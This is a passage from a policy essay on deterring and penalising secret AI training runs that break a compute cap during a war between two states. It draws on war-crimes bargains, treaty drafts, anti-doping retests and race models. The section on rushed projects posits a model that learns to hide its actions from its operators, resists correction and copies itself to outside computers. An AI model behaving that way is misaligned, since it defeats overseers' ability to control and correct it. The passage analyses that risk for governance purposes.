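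A's interest in the model itself could also protect B. Japan's Unit 731, an army unit in occupied Manchuria, developed biological weapons and killed thousands of prisoners, many of them in experiments. After Japan's surrender, American officials wanted the results. The unit's commander, Shiro Ishii, asked for immunity in return for them, and US authorities in effect granted it to him and his colleagues. One American investigator reported in December 1947 that the data had cost 250,000 yen to collect, a tiny fraction of what the research had cost Japan. (Japan had signed the 1925 protocol against germ warfare but had not ratified it, so this was a bargain over atrocities more than over a broken treaty.)

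The Soviet Union was not part of the bargain and tried 12 Japanese servicemen for biological warfare in 1949, so a deal with one victor doesn't bind the others. But B may only need to satisfy A. If A's engineers have kept to the cap for years, B's weights, training data and staff could be worth more to A than a conviction, and A could copy the weights in hours. B's leaders might even see the forbidden model as insurance, since they could offer it to A in return for leniency if they lost.

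Peace terms can have the same effect even when interest in the technology plays no part. At Locarno, Britain and France got Germany to promise to respect its western borders, but did not make German disarmament a condition.

A change of government gives the injured state another reason to be lenient. Britain went easy on Germany partly because it wanted the country's weak new democracy to survive. Soviet officials decided to build the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1979, six years before Gorbachev took power, so he could give it up without admitting to a bad decision of his own. Syria recovered its voting rights after Assad fell. This leniency is sensible, since a severe penalty would hurt people who did not cheat and give a new government less reason to open the archives. But it also means leaders who order a forbidden run can expect their successors to face a mild penalty or none.

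### When A has a reason to keep quiet

A might also decide not to tell anyone what the logs show. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising a violation can weaken the rule in two ways. When a state learns that violations are more common than it had thought, it expects less disgrace if it breaks the rule too. And a state that the violation threatens directly may break the rule to defend itself.

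Their mathematical model has three states: a possible violator, an enforcer that can see what the violator does, and a third state that can't. If the violator cheats, the enforcer chooses whether to reveal it, and the third state then decides whether to cheat as well. Revealing the violation makes sense if the enforcer has enough leverage to reverse it, but otherwise it may only lead the third state to cheat too.

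Carnegie and Carson examined declassified American documents on nuclear proliferation and found that US leaders obscured other states' violations when they thought a nuclear programme could no longer be reversed and would lead other states to follow. In other cases, US leaders shared what they knew and organised a response.

The argument is about one country's handling of nuclear secrets, but it also applies well to AI. B can copy the weights before inspectors arrive, so A may conclude that it can't reverse the violation. If the logs were published, other countries that follow the same cap would learn that a rival has a forbidden model and that the cap didn't prevent it. A might therefore say nothing in public and privately demand that B hand over the model. That could still hurt B, but keeping the violation secret would rule out penalties that need other states' help.

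A and B could take the choice away from A by having a neutral body open the logs and publish its finding. This would make exposure more certain, but it would also cause the damage that Carnegie and Carson describe. If the neutral body instead reported to all the parties in confidence, B would be spared some disgrace, but the states most likely to feel threatened would still find out. Concealment is also harmful, because states that suspect it lose confidence in the enforcement of the whole agreement.

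### Penalties fixed in advance

In most of these cases, somebody had to choose a penalty when they had good reasons not to. A and B could instead choose it before the war, when neither knows which of them will be tempted to cheat. They could write into the treaty that a violation automatically leads to the loss of chip supplies or of assets held abroad.

Proposals for AI agreements contain several penalties of this kind:

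- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that violators could lose the licences their chips need in order to run, have their chips shut themselves down, or face trade restrictions.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". Its members would restrict exports of large quantities of advanced chips to any state that an international agency had not found compliant, and would reconsider if the state came back into line.

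Much less has been written about who would impose the penalties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, considers only whether the technical methods are feasible and explicitly leaves out the institutions that would punish violations.

A treaty can make a penalty hard to block. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if another party formally complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies on the Council could not stop the sanctions alone. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, two months after the 12-day war, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China called the step legally void. The sanctions returned despite the war and the opposition of two great powers, but fixing the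 penalty in advance neither obliged those powers to help enforce it nor got inspectors into the bombed sites.

### A draft treaty and its penalties

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed AI example, a full draft treaty with a commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the cap in the example of A and B, and require states to keep every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility.

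A council initially made up of the United States and China oversees the treaty. A state under suspicion must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council finds a violation, no penalty is automatic, but the council can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls protective actions.

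The council also needs consensus for every decision to act. The draft doesn't appear to exclude a member from decisions about its own conduct, so a finding against the United States or China would seem to need that country's consent. If A and B made up such a council, B could probably block a ruling against itself even if the logs clearly showed that it had cheated.

A party can take protective actions without the council's approval. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it should first try milder measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions and an appeal to the Security Council. The other parties agree not to retaliate. The draft also treats any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which makes the accuser's case easier to make.

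These powers are meant to stop dangerous development, and the party using them must end its action once the threat is gone. This limit is sensible, but it makes protective actions a poor penalty for a violation two years earlier. If B used its forbidden model to win a campaign and then verifiably destroyed it, A would have nothing left to stop. In Iklé's terms, the draft mainly provides for restoring the situation. An order to surrender hardware comes closer to punishment, but the council must consent to it.

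The draft is stricter with states that leave. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment out of its territory, into the council's control, or disable them permanently. States outside the treaty can expect sellers to refuse them AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers are hard to enforce, and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

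The draft leaves out stronger options that its commentary mentions. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. They could make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences. Or they could place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

### Whether the penalties survive a war

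A shutdown switch would probably not last beyond the first day of the war. A would use it as a weapon as soon as the war began, or B would disconnect it beforehand. If the switch worked, B would have no chips for a forbidden run, and nobody would need to deter one. Knowing this, neither government is likely to accept the switch unless it thinks war is very unlikely.

Licences might work better if neutral countries controlled them. B would need renewals throughout the war, and the neutral countries could refuse to renew after the ceasefire until B had passed its inspection. But B would have years to look for a way to run its chips without a licence. It would also have to trust the neutral countries not to switch off its chips under pressure from A.

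Cutting off B's chip supply would be a slow penalty. Suppose B has to replace a fifth of its chips each year because they wear out or become obsolete. After two years without new ones, it would still have about 64% of its fleet. This loss would matter to a government that planned to rebuild its economy around AI, but it would not undo a military victory. The cutoff would matter much less if B made its own chips, and Scher and colleagues note that China already has an emerging supply chain. The states selling chips would also all have to keep refusing to supply B. According to Scher and Thiergart, export controls shared among countries seem difficult to protect against a member that later abandons them.

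Money or data centres that B keeps in A's territory can't be used to penalise cheating later, because A will seize them when the war starts, whether or not B cheats. Assets in a neutral country could remain untouched during the war and pass to A if the inspectors found a violation. But the penalty couldn't exceed the value of those assets, and no government would deposit enough in peacetime to outweigh a chance of avoiding defeat.

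The war may leave B with more at stake than any deposit would. A and its allies will have frozen B's assets and stopped selling it chips. The agreement could specify in advance that these measures continue until B has opened its logs and passed the inspection. A would not have to decide to impose new penalties, and B would remain under the measures if it refused inspection as well as if it was found to have cheated. This seems the most promising fixed penalty if B depends on trade. It would need an exception for records lost to known attacks. It could also weaken as other states sought to trade with B again, as the sanctions on Iraq did.

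The peace negotiation threatens all of these arrangements more than the fighting does, because A may trade away the penalty along with the inspection. The draft treaty makes this easy because its council can change any article by consensus. If A and B were the only members, the two governments with the strongest reasons to overlook the violation could rewrite the penalty during the negotiation.

Third states could block the penalty if the treaty required their consent. Koch and colleagues think agreements with many members are harder to enforce, though the only success among their cases is also the only purely bilateral one. Their objection is strongest when members have to agree on a punishment. If the penalty instead stands until members agree to lift it, states that don't care about the violation will tend to leave it in place, but they would still have to turn down B's business while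 it lasted.

The treaty also has to define what triggers the penalty just as carefully. Ifft says that inspection teams usually report an "ambiguity" and leave governments to decide whether it is a violation. If the penalty depends on that decision, A can still trade it away. The treaty could instead tie the penalty to a technical result, such as a logged fingerprint for which B can't produce a matching training transcript. B's government would then know in month eight which result would trigger a ban on its chip imports, although it could still hope that the states selling the chips would lose patience with the ban.

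## How leaders at war weigh a later penalty

A treaty can fix B's penalty in advance and make it hard to block, but in month eight the penalty is still several years away and may never come, while the front may collapse within weeks. Most research on how people weigh a punishment like this deals with ordinary crime.

### Certainty, severity and delay

Tyler (2024) concludes from the criminology literature that the likelihood of a punishment influences behaviour most, then its speed, then its severity. Nagin argues more specifically in *Deterrence* that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the legal consequences that follow.

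Harsher sentences have mostly had small effects on crime. In California, a third serious offence could bring 25 years or more in prison, and people who already had two such convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one. In Richmond, Virginia, longer federal sentences for gun crime had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida didn't commit noticeably fewer crimes when they turned 18 and became liable to adult penalties. Extra policing has worked better than harsher sentences. When police roughly doubled their patrols at randomly chosen trouble spots, calls about crime there fell by 6% to 13%.

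This casts doubt on one trade-off in the condition for deterrence, that a penalty of 28 times B's gain makes up for a 95% chance that B can refuse inspection. If B's leaders respond to risk as Nagin's offenders do, they will largely ignore such a penalty, and A would do better to improve its chances of getting inspectors in. The comparison is rough, since a cabinet with analysts may calculate more carefully than those offenders. Severity also matters. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

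Nagin also distinguishes between police acting as sentinels, whose presence stops people from offending, and police catching offenders afterwards. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels and finds only limited evidence that catching offenders deters crime. Inspection after a war provides no sentinels during it, because the inspectors left when the war began. Deterring secret AI training may depend less on sentinels than deterring street crime does. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, but the effect on fraud was smaller. Covert development is probably more like fraud, though one episode in occupied Denmark is weak evidence.

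The effect of delay is less clear. Most people would rather pay a fine later, but a person facing prison might reasonably want to get it over with. *Dreading delayed punishment* (Jaynes and Wilson, 2022) suggests that people may prefer prompt punishment because waiting for it is unpleasant. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, Buckenmaier and colleagues found that immediate punishment and the most delayed punishment deterred equally well, while delays in between deterred less.

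Some of the best field evidence on delayed punishment comes from speed cameras in a town near Prague. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, studied a backlog that delayed some tickets by up to three months, then had the local authority process later tickets in random order. Drivers became 34% to 44% less likely to speed after they received a ticket, and late tickets worked as well as prompt ones. But these drivers had already been punished once, so the study doesn't show whether expecting a late ticket makes a driver more willing to speed. Three months is also short compared with a war.

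A second result may matter more for B. When tickets were at least four weeks late, the share of drivers who paid on time fell by 7% to 9%, probably because the delay made enforcement look weak. If A says nothing about the promised inspection for two years, B could also conclude that enforcement is weak.

Ordinary impatience wouldn't make the threat of a later penalty ineffective. A leader who cares 10% less about a penalty for each year of delay gives one three years away 73% of the weight of an immediate one, so δ in the condition for deterrence would be 0.73. δ could be much closer to zero if the leader expects to be out of power when the penalty comes.

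### Stored samples in sport

Anti-doping agencies already run a system of delayed detection. They store athletes' samples and test them again when laboratories have better methods. Samples from the 2012 London Olympics could be used against an athlete for eight years, and for samples collected since 2015 the limit is ten, according to ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022). (The ITA, or International Testing Agency, runs the Olympic anti-doping programme.)

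These retests have caught many athletes who passed the first time. The International Olympic Committee selected 1,053 samples for retesting from the 4,800 tests at the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and by August 2017 it had found 65 doping cases, according to German Sport University Cologne's *IOC*. Laboratories also retested 2,727 samples from London and found 73 violations, and athletes lost 31 medals as a result. Weightlifters committed 61 of the violations at the two Games, and 34 of those weightlifters had won medals. According to *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, the weightlifters had stopped taking steroids early enough to pass the tests of the day. Laboratories later learned to detect longer-lasting traces, which doubled the period in which they could detect some steroids.

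All of these athletes doped while the Olympic Committee was storing samples, so the prospect of a retest didn't deter them. We can't tell from the figures how many others it did deter. Retests from the 2016 Rio Olympics had produced only ten positive findings by January 2026 (ITA 2026), and ITA reported another in March. The drop from London's 73 may not be due to deterrence, because the test that detected most of the London cases was already in use during the Rio Games (ITA 2023), so fewer such cases were left for retests to find.

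Athletes think retesting deters to some extent. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* (Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 2018) asked 146 German cyclists and track and field athletes to rate anti-doping measures from 1 (not effective) to 5 (very effective). More follow-up testing scored 3.7, behind better diagnostics at 4.3 and longer bans at 4.0. The paper also cites an earlier study in which athletes thought the risk of a later positive retest deterred half as much as the risk of being caught soon after giving the sample. If B's leaders felt the same way, the penalty needed to deter them would double.

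*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) simulates a trade-off in drug testing for athletes. The longer an agency keeps a sample, the better its chance of detecting a drug, but the later the sanction comes. By the study's regression equation, keeping ten samples per competition for eight years, rather than two samples for two years, lowers the share of athletes who dope by only about 1.5 percentage points. Much of this result follows from the simulation's assumptions, and nobody has the data to check it fully against real athletes.

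The comparison with sport probably makes a later inspection look like a stronger deterrent than it is. The anti-doping agency holds an athlete's sample, whereas B would hold its own logs. B could also avoid the inspection by winning the war, but an athlete who wins a race can still be retested. Losing a war is also more serious than losing a medal. But the simulation study notes that athletes near the end of their careers have less to fear from a long ban, and a leader who expects to lose power after a defeat similarly has less to fear from a later penalty.

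### Leaders who expect to fall

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modelled a leader whose public will remove him if he fails in war. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, the leader will lose office if he accepts defeat now and faces the same penalty if he is defeated later, so he may fight on even when peace would be better for the country. A bank manager whose bank is already insolvent has the same reason to make risky loans.

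A forbidden training run is this kind of gamble. Suppose again that B can refuse inspection only if it wins, and that B's leader keeps power only if B wins. If the model would raise B's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, and inspectors never miss the run, cheating adds 10 percentage points to the leader's chance of keeping power but brings a 70% chance of the penalty. A personal penalty just over a seventh as bad as losing power would therefore deter the leader.

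A later penalty deters a wartime leader only if it adds to what the leader would already suffer by losing power. Sanctions on the country's exports would mostly hurt its next government, and a leader who already expects to be executed has little left to lose.

Goemans (2000) argues in *War and Punishment* that what happens to leaders after a defeat depends on their type of regime. Democratic leaders usually lose only their office. A dictator who can crush all opposition may survive a moderate defeat, as Saddam Hussein did in 1991. Leaders of regimes in between risk exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat. When these leaders learn they are losing, they have little reason to settle for modest terms and may take bigger risks instead.

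Goemans applies this to imperial Germany, whose decision on submarine warfare in January 1917 resembles B's. Germany had promised the United States in May 1916 that its submarines would not sink merchant ships without warning. The head of its naval staff now argued that breaking the promise would force Britain to make peace within five months, before American troops could matter. Germany's leaders went ahead even though they knew that the United States would probably enter the war, which it did in April. The penalty they risked was severe and likely to arrive within months, whereas a later inspection would threaten B with something slower and less certain. Iraq's attempt in 1990 to build a bomb while inspectors were still visiting looks like a similar gamble.

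If Goemans is right, a personal penalty should be most effective at deterring leaders who could otherwise lose a war and remain free. A prime minister who would only lose an election, for example, still has liberty and a reputation to protect.

The same penalty can prolong the war once that prime minister has cheated. Before the training run, peace would mean losing an election. Afterwards it would also mean exposing the logs to inspectors and perhaps facing trial, so the prime minister has a new reason to keep fighting or to insist on terms that leave the logs sealed. *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (Prorok 2017) found a related pattern in civil wars. When the International Criminal Court became involved, wars were less likely to end if the leaders faced little risk of punishment at home. The court's threat made less difference if they already faced severe punishment there.

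A and B could offer a lighter penalty to a government that stops and confesses before the ceasefire. This would give a leader who had already cheated a reason to stop, but it would also make starting a forbidden run less risky. The penalty for a government that confesses would have to grow as the run went on. Otherwise, B could use the model for a year, then confess and still get the lightest penalty.

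### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court offers a more direct test of whether a later personal penalty restrains leaders during a war. It opened in 2002 and tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, Jo and Simmons (2016) examined how many civilians governments and rebel groups deliberately killed in countries with civil wars between 1989 and 2011. They compared states that had joined the court with states that hadn't, controlling for other differences. Governments tended to kill fewer civilians once their states had joined. The evidence of a similar change among rebels was weaker, and mainly concerned groups that wanted to be recognized as legitimate.

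States choose whether to join, and a government that doesn't plan to kill civilians risks little by joining, so membership may be a sign of restraint more than a cause of it. Statistical adjustments can only partly correct for this.

The International Criminal Court didn't convict anyone until March 2012, after the period that Jo and Simmons studied, so no government in their data had seen it punish a leader. The prospect of an investigation and public disgrace may have been enough to make member states behave better, which would fit Nagin's finding that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. But something else may explain the improvement. The court's record with leaders already in power is discouraging. It issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009, but he stayed in office until his own army removed him in 2019.

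Even if the court does save lives, B's leaders would be harder to restrain than governments that kill civilians. Those governments can often stop without losing the war, but B's generals want the forbidden model because they think it could prevent defeat. The court also has no power to try anyone for exceeding a cap on AI training, so A and B would have to create that offence themselves.

### When each side fears the other

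So far, B has wanted the forbidden model for its own sake. A government might instead prefer that neither side had one, and cheat only because it expects its rival to cheat. The table gives made-up payoffs for this case, with B's first.

| | A keeps to the cap | A cheats |
|---|---|---|
| B keeps to the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| B cheats | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

B does best by matching A's choice. If $q$ is the probability that A keeps to the cap, B's expected payoff is $3q$ from complying and $2q + (1-q)$ from cheating, so B complies if $q$ is above 50%.

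Suppose the expected penalty from a later inspection takes 0.5 off the payoff from cheating. B then complies if $q$ is above 25%. The same is true for A, and B knows this, so B also has more reason to trust A. A small penalty can therefore help a lot, even if it would never deter a government that wanted the model whether or not its rival complied. If cheating alone paid 4 instead of 2, B would cheat whatever it believed about A, unless the expected penalty was above 1.

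But B could easily lose this trust while the logs stay sealed. If B's spies report a large new data centre in A, B's confidence might fall from 60% to 20%, and A has no evidence to show that would restore it. An interim inspection could provide that evidence.

B also has to believe that the prospect of later inspection worries A. If A is winning, B may assume that A expects to refuse inspectors after the war and is already cheating. So the threat of inspection reassures the losing side least, and that side also has the strongest motive to gamble.

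Researchers who model AI races disagree about how often the situation is one of trust. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can give up some safety for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the risk of disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and somewhere between 0 and 1 if a rival wins safely, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other. Teams give up more safety when there are more of them or when they are more hostile.

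They also tend to cut more corners when they know more about each other's capabilities. This gives A and B a reason to limit what an interim inspection reveals. A report that A has kept to the cap reassures B, but if it also reveals that A's permitted models are slightly better than B's, it could give B a reason to race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a moratorium on superintelligence between two states and let a disaster be much worse than losing to the rival. Each state either pauses or races, and if a racing state wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. $C$ is the cost of the catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1. Suppose the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about the technology (the model's $\sigma$ is 0.1). The paper's formulas then give three ranges:

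- If $C$ is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If $C$ is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- If $C$ is above about 8.9, both pause whatever they expect.

At $C = 3$, the payoffs have the same order as in the table above. A state gets 0.50 if both pause, 0.33 if it races alone, −0.03 if both race and −0.19 if it pauses alone. It will pause if it thinks the other state is at least 48% likely to pause.

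At $C = 1$, racing alone is worth 0.57, more than the 0.50 from a mutual pause, so both states race. The model has no later inspection, but we can add one as an expected penalty for racing. A penalty of 0.1 makes a mutual pause possible, though each state must be about 81% sure the other will pause. With a penalty of 0.2, 11% is enough. Modest improvements to a later inspection could therefore matter a lot to two governments that are close to trusting each other.

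War probably pushes governments towards racing. In Armstrong's model, if the teams are as hostile as possible, each sees a rival's victory as being as bad as a disaster. A government that faces conquest may take the same view, which would put $C$ near zero in the 2026 model. A state that is behind in AI is also harder to persuade to pause. If the state that is ahead would win an equal race 73% of the time, it will match its rival's pause once $C$ is above about 0.4, but the state that is behind will do so only once $C$ is above about 2.8.

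Roussel and colleagues argue that governments now see losing control of AI as more damaging than they once did, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. But none of this evidence comes from governments at war. Their model also covers only a single decision, while B could reconsider every month.

### The people who would do the work

B's leader can't train a model alone. Engineers must write and run the code, officials must assign chips and electricity, and firms may have to supply the data centre. Many of these people can expect decades of work after the war, under whatever government comes next. Prosecution or exclusion from their profession may worry them more than it worries a leader who expects to lose power anyway.

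In November 1961, three months after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, West Germany opened an office in Salzgitter to record killings at the border and other abuses for later prosecution. Its staff hoped that border guards and officials would hold back if they knew their actions were being recorded. The office recorded about 40,000 cases, and after reunification German courts convicted a number of guards, most of whom received suspended sentences. East Germany's government demanded the office's closure in 1980, but it is not known whether many guards held their fire because of it.

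Engineers who fear a later trial could refuse to take part or tell someone about the run. Even a small chance that any one of them reports it adds up. If 200 people know about the run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 18%. (The chances wouldn't be independent in practice, since colleagues influence each other and the government would choose people it trusted.)

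The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, suggests that the chance of an insider telling the public can be very low in wartime. The project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, though most didn't know what they were making, and none of them told the public. Joseph Rotblat, who left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb project, is the only scientist known to have quit on moral grounds. But Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the secret to the Soviet Union, the most important rival.

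An engineer in B who refused to work on the model would be fairly certain of immediate punishment, while any punishment for obeying would be distant and doubtful. Many would also think the model was saving their country. Reporting the work would be even riskier than refusing, because in wartime it could count as treason. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison, even though Israel was not fighting a major war at the time.

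Firms that sell abroad may worry more easily than engineers, since they could lose foreign customers. The record of punishing firms is mixed. After the Second World War, an American tribunal convicted 13 managers of the chemical company IG Farben for plunder or the use of slave labour, but their longest sentence was eight years. The arms manufacturer Alfried Krupp received 12 years in 1948 and was free, with his property restored, by early 1951. A director who remembered this might expect the winners to soon want the factories running again.

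Fear of later liability can still help A even if nobody refuses. An official who expects questions after the war has good reason to ask for written orders and keep copies. An engineer might keep a private record to show that superiors made the decision. These records would give inspectors more evidence, including of preparations that the chips would never log. B's leaders have to take that into account.

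A and B could encourage reporting by making it a crime under both countries' laws to knowingly take part in a run above the cap, and by promising immunity and a safe place to live to anyone who reports one early to a neutral body. It isn't clear how many people would accept. A leniency programme for dopers who confess got an average rating of 3.0 out of 5 from the German athletes, the second lowest of the 12 measures that both groups rated. B could also reduce the number of people who know by giving more of the engineering to AI agents. If only 20 people have to know about the run instead of 200, and each still has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does falls from 87% to 18%.

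## Discovery after a dangerous system has been built

If AI agents do most of the engineering on B's secret run, fewer people can report it, and fewer people check what the finished model does. The penalties discussed so far address only the risk that B cheats and gets away with it. But even if inspectors catch B and B bears the full penalty, its model may already have done harm that no penalty can reverse.

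The danger can end without B being punished, and vice versa. If B uses its model to plan artillery fire and deletes it at the ceasefire, A may never punish B, but the model no longer threatens anyone. If the model has spread to computers that B doesn't control, cutting off B's trade for a generation may not make A any safer.

### How a rushed project could go wrong

A *misaligned system* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and may resist correction. Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by training it on tasks and rewarding good results, and a model can earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. For example, if B rewards its model for breaking into A's networks without setting off alarms, the model may also get better at hiding what it does from B's operators. Careful testing can catch some of this before anyone relies on the model, but B's generals want to use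 it as soon as possible.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models how hurrying makes a system less likely to be safe. If developers spend a time $\tau$ on safety research, the chance that their system is safe is $1-e^{-\lambda\tau}$, where $\lambda$ measures how quickly the research improves that chance. If a year of this research would give B a 90% chance of a safe system, six months would give it 68% and three months 44%. The curve is an assumption, and nobody knows the real value of $\lambda$. Secrecy probably makes B's odds worse, because B can't bring in outside testers and will tend to leave out engineers who might object.

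In the earlier example of a 24-month war, B finishes its training run in month 12. After the ceasefire, inspectors match a fingerprint in the logs to a training transcript and prove that B broke the cap. But the model's weights could be on drives all over the country, because copying them takes hours at most and doesn't show up in logs that record only training. B's air defences may also depend on the model, so the generals will say that switching it off would expose the country to attack. If the system is misaligned and has copied itself to outside computers, B can't hand it over even if it wants to.

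Daley (2026) says in *Proving the Negative* that an inspection regime provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model. Daley is discussing an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The main benefit of that agreement to each side is warning, so late discovery defeats its purpose. A cap like the one between A and B is also meant to prevent the run, and the prospect of a later inspection might still help with that.

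Daley thinks timely warning is possible because a large training run needs so many chips and so much power and coordination that it can leave evidence before the model is finished. To use that evidence, the agreement would need chips that report on a run while it is under way, a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and consequences agreed in advance. Sealed logs preserve some of the same evidence, but nobody reads them until it is too late for a warning to help.

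### Timely detection in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have a standard for how soon they need to find a violation. The IAEA checks civilian nuclear programmes mainly to ensure timely detection of any diversion of enough material for a weapon (Panda, 2026, *Trust, but P(verify)*). The agency defines enough as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

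The deadline, like the critical time in the earlier model, depends on how fast a state could make bomb parts. The IAEA gives its estimates of these conversion times in its 2022 safeguards glossary. The 2001 edition lists the detection goals that the agency used to decide how often to inspect.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
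| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

(The agency may allow more time in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.)

Under the IAEA's guidance, which NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* examines, detection times should roughly match conversion times. They don't for plutonium metal, which is inspected monthly. A state that diverted some the day after an inspection could have bomb parts almost three weeks before the next one. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because the conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs, and they leave out the time it takes to move the material and assemble the bomb.

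The same cautious assumptions would give AI inspectors very little time. Suppose B has its chips installed, its data ready and its code tested. By Shavit's figures, a run that just reaches the cap takes about 114,000 chip-days, so all 100,000 of B's chips together could finish it in little more than a day. They could finish a run ten times as large in under two weeks, which is close to the conversion time for plutonium metal. A government at war could rarely spare every chip, and the four-month run on a tenth of the fleet is more realistic. Even so, inspectors would have to come every few months to meet the nuclear standard. If B started that run in month eight of a two-year war, an inspection after the war would find it a year after B finished the model.

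Panda cautions against treating all nuclear verification as the same. The IAEA checks that civilian programmes stay civilian, while arms control agreements between rivals have various aims, such as showing that neither side has more missiles than it promised. When each side has a thousand missiles, discovering ten extra late changes little. A late check on AI might be acceptable too if a forbidden model gave B only a modest advantage in planning. The stricter standard makes sense if a single violation could produce a system that nobody can stop. The agreement should specify which of these dangers the cap is meant to prevent.

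### AI progress over the length of a war

Late discovery also matters more when the technology changes quickly. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of tasks, mostly software work, that AI models can complete. It measures length by how long the tasks take skilled people, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. In METR's original chart, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

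If the trend held during the war, the best models at month 24 could do tasks eight times as long as the best models could at month 12, when B finishes its model. Even if A knew about B's first step, it might not have time to respond to the next. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that fast progress could leave a state less time to notice a rival's breakthrough and act on it. B's model may also be out of date by the time inspectors arrive, and so less valuable as a weapon. But an old misaligned system can still do damage, and B may have used it to design newer ones.

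There are several reasons not to take the eightfold figure as a forecast for a war:

- **The tasks are easy to check.** METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise cautions that recent gains may not extend to work whose results are hard to verify. Finding a flaw in A's networks is easy to verify, since the attack either works or doesn't. Judging whether A is bluffing about an offensive is much harder to verify, so progress there may be slower.
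- **Equal multiples aren't equally hard.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.
- **Real work is messier than a benchmark.** Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

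The doubling time looks fairly solid. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The task lengths were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

None of this analysis covers a war between two leading AI states. The trend comes from companies that could keep buying chips and hiring staff. B might have only the chips it had when the war began, minus those A destroyed, or it might give one laboratory more electricity than any company could get in peacetime. B's progress could therefore be slower or faster than the trend.

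A long war can also make the cap obsolete. Daley points out that better algorithms may allow a permitted run to produce what the limit was meant to prevent, and that models can gain abilities without a new training run if they use more computation when answering. Inspectors might then find from B's logs that it had complied throughout, yet still had a dangerous system. The prospect of a penalty can't deter this, because B has broken no rule. A and B could agree on a cap that falls each year, but they would have to guess before the war how fast algorithms would improve.

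### Whether the danger itself deters

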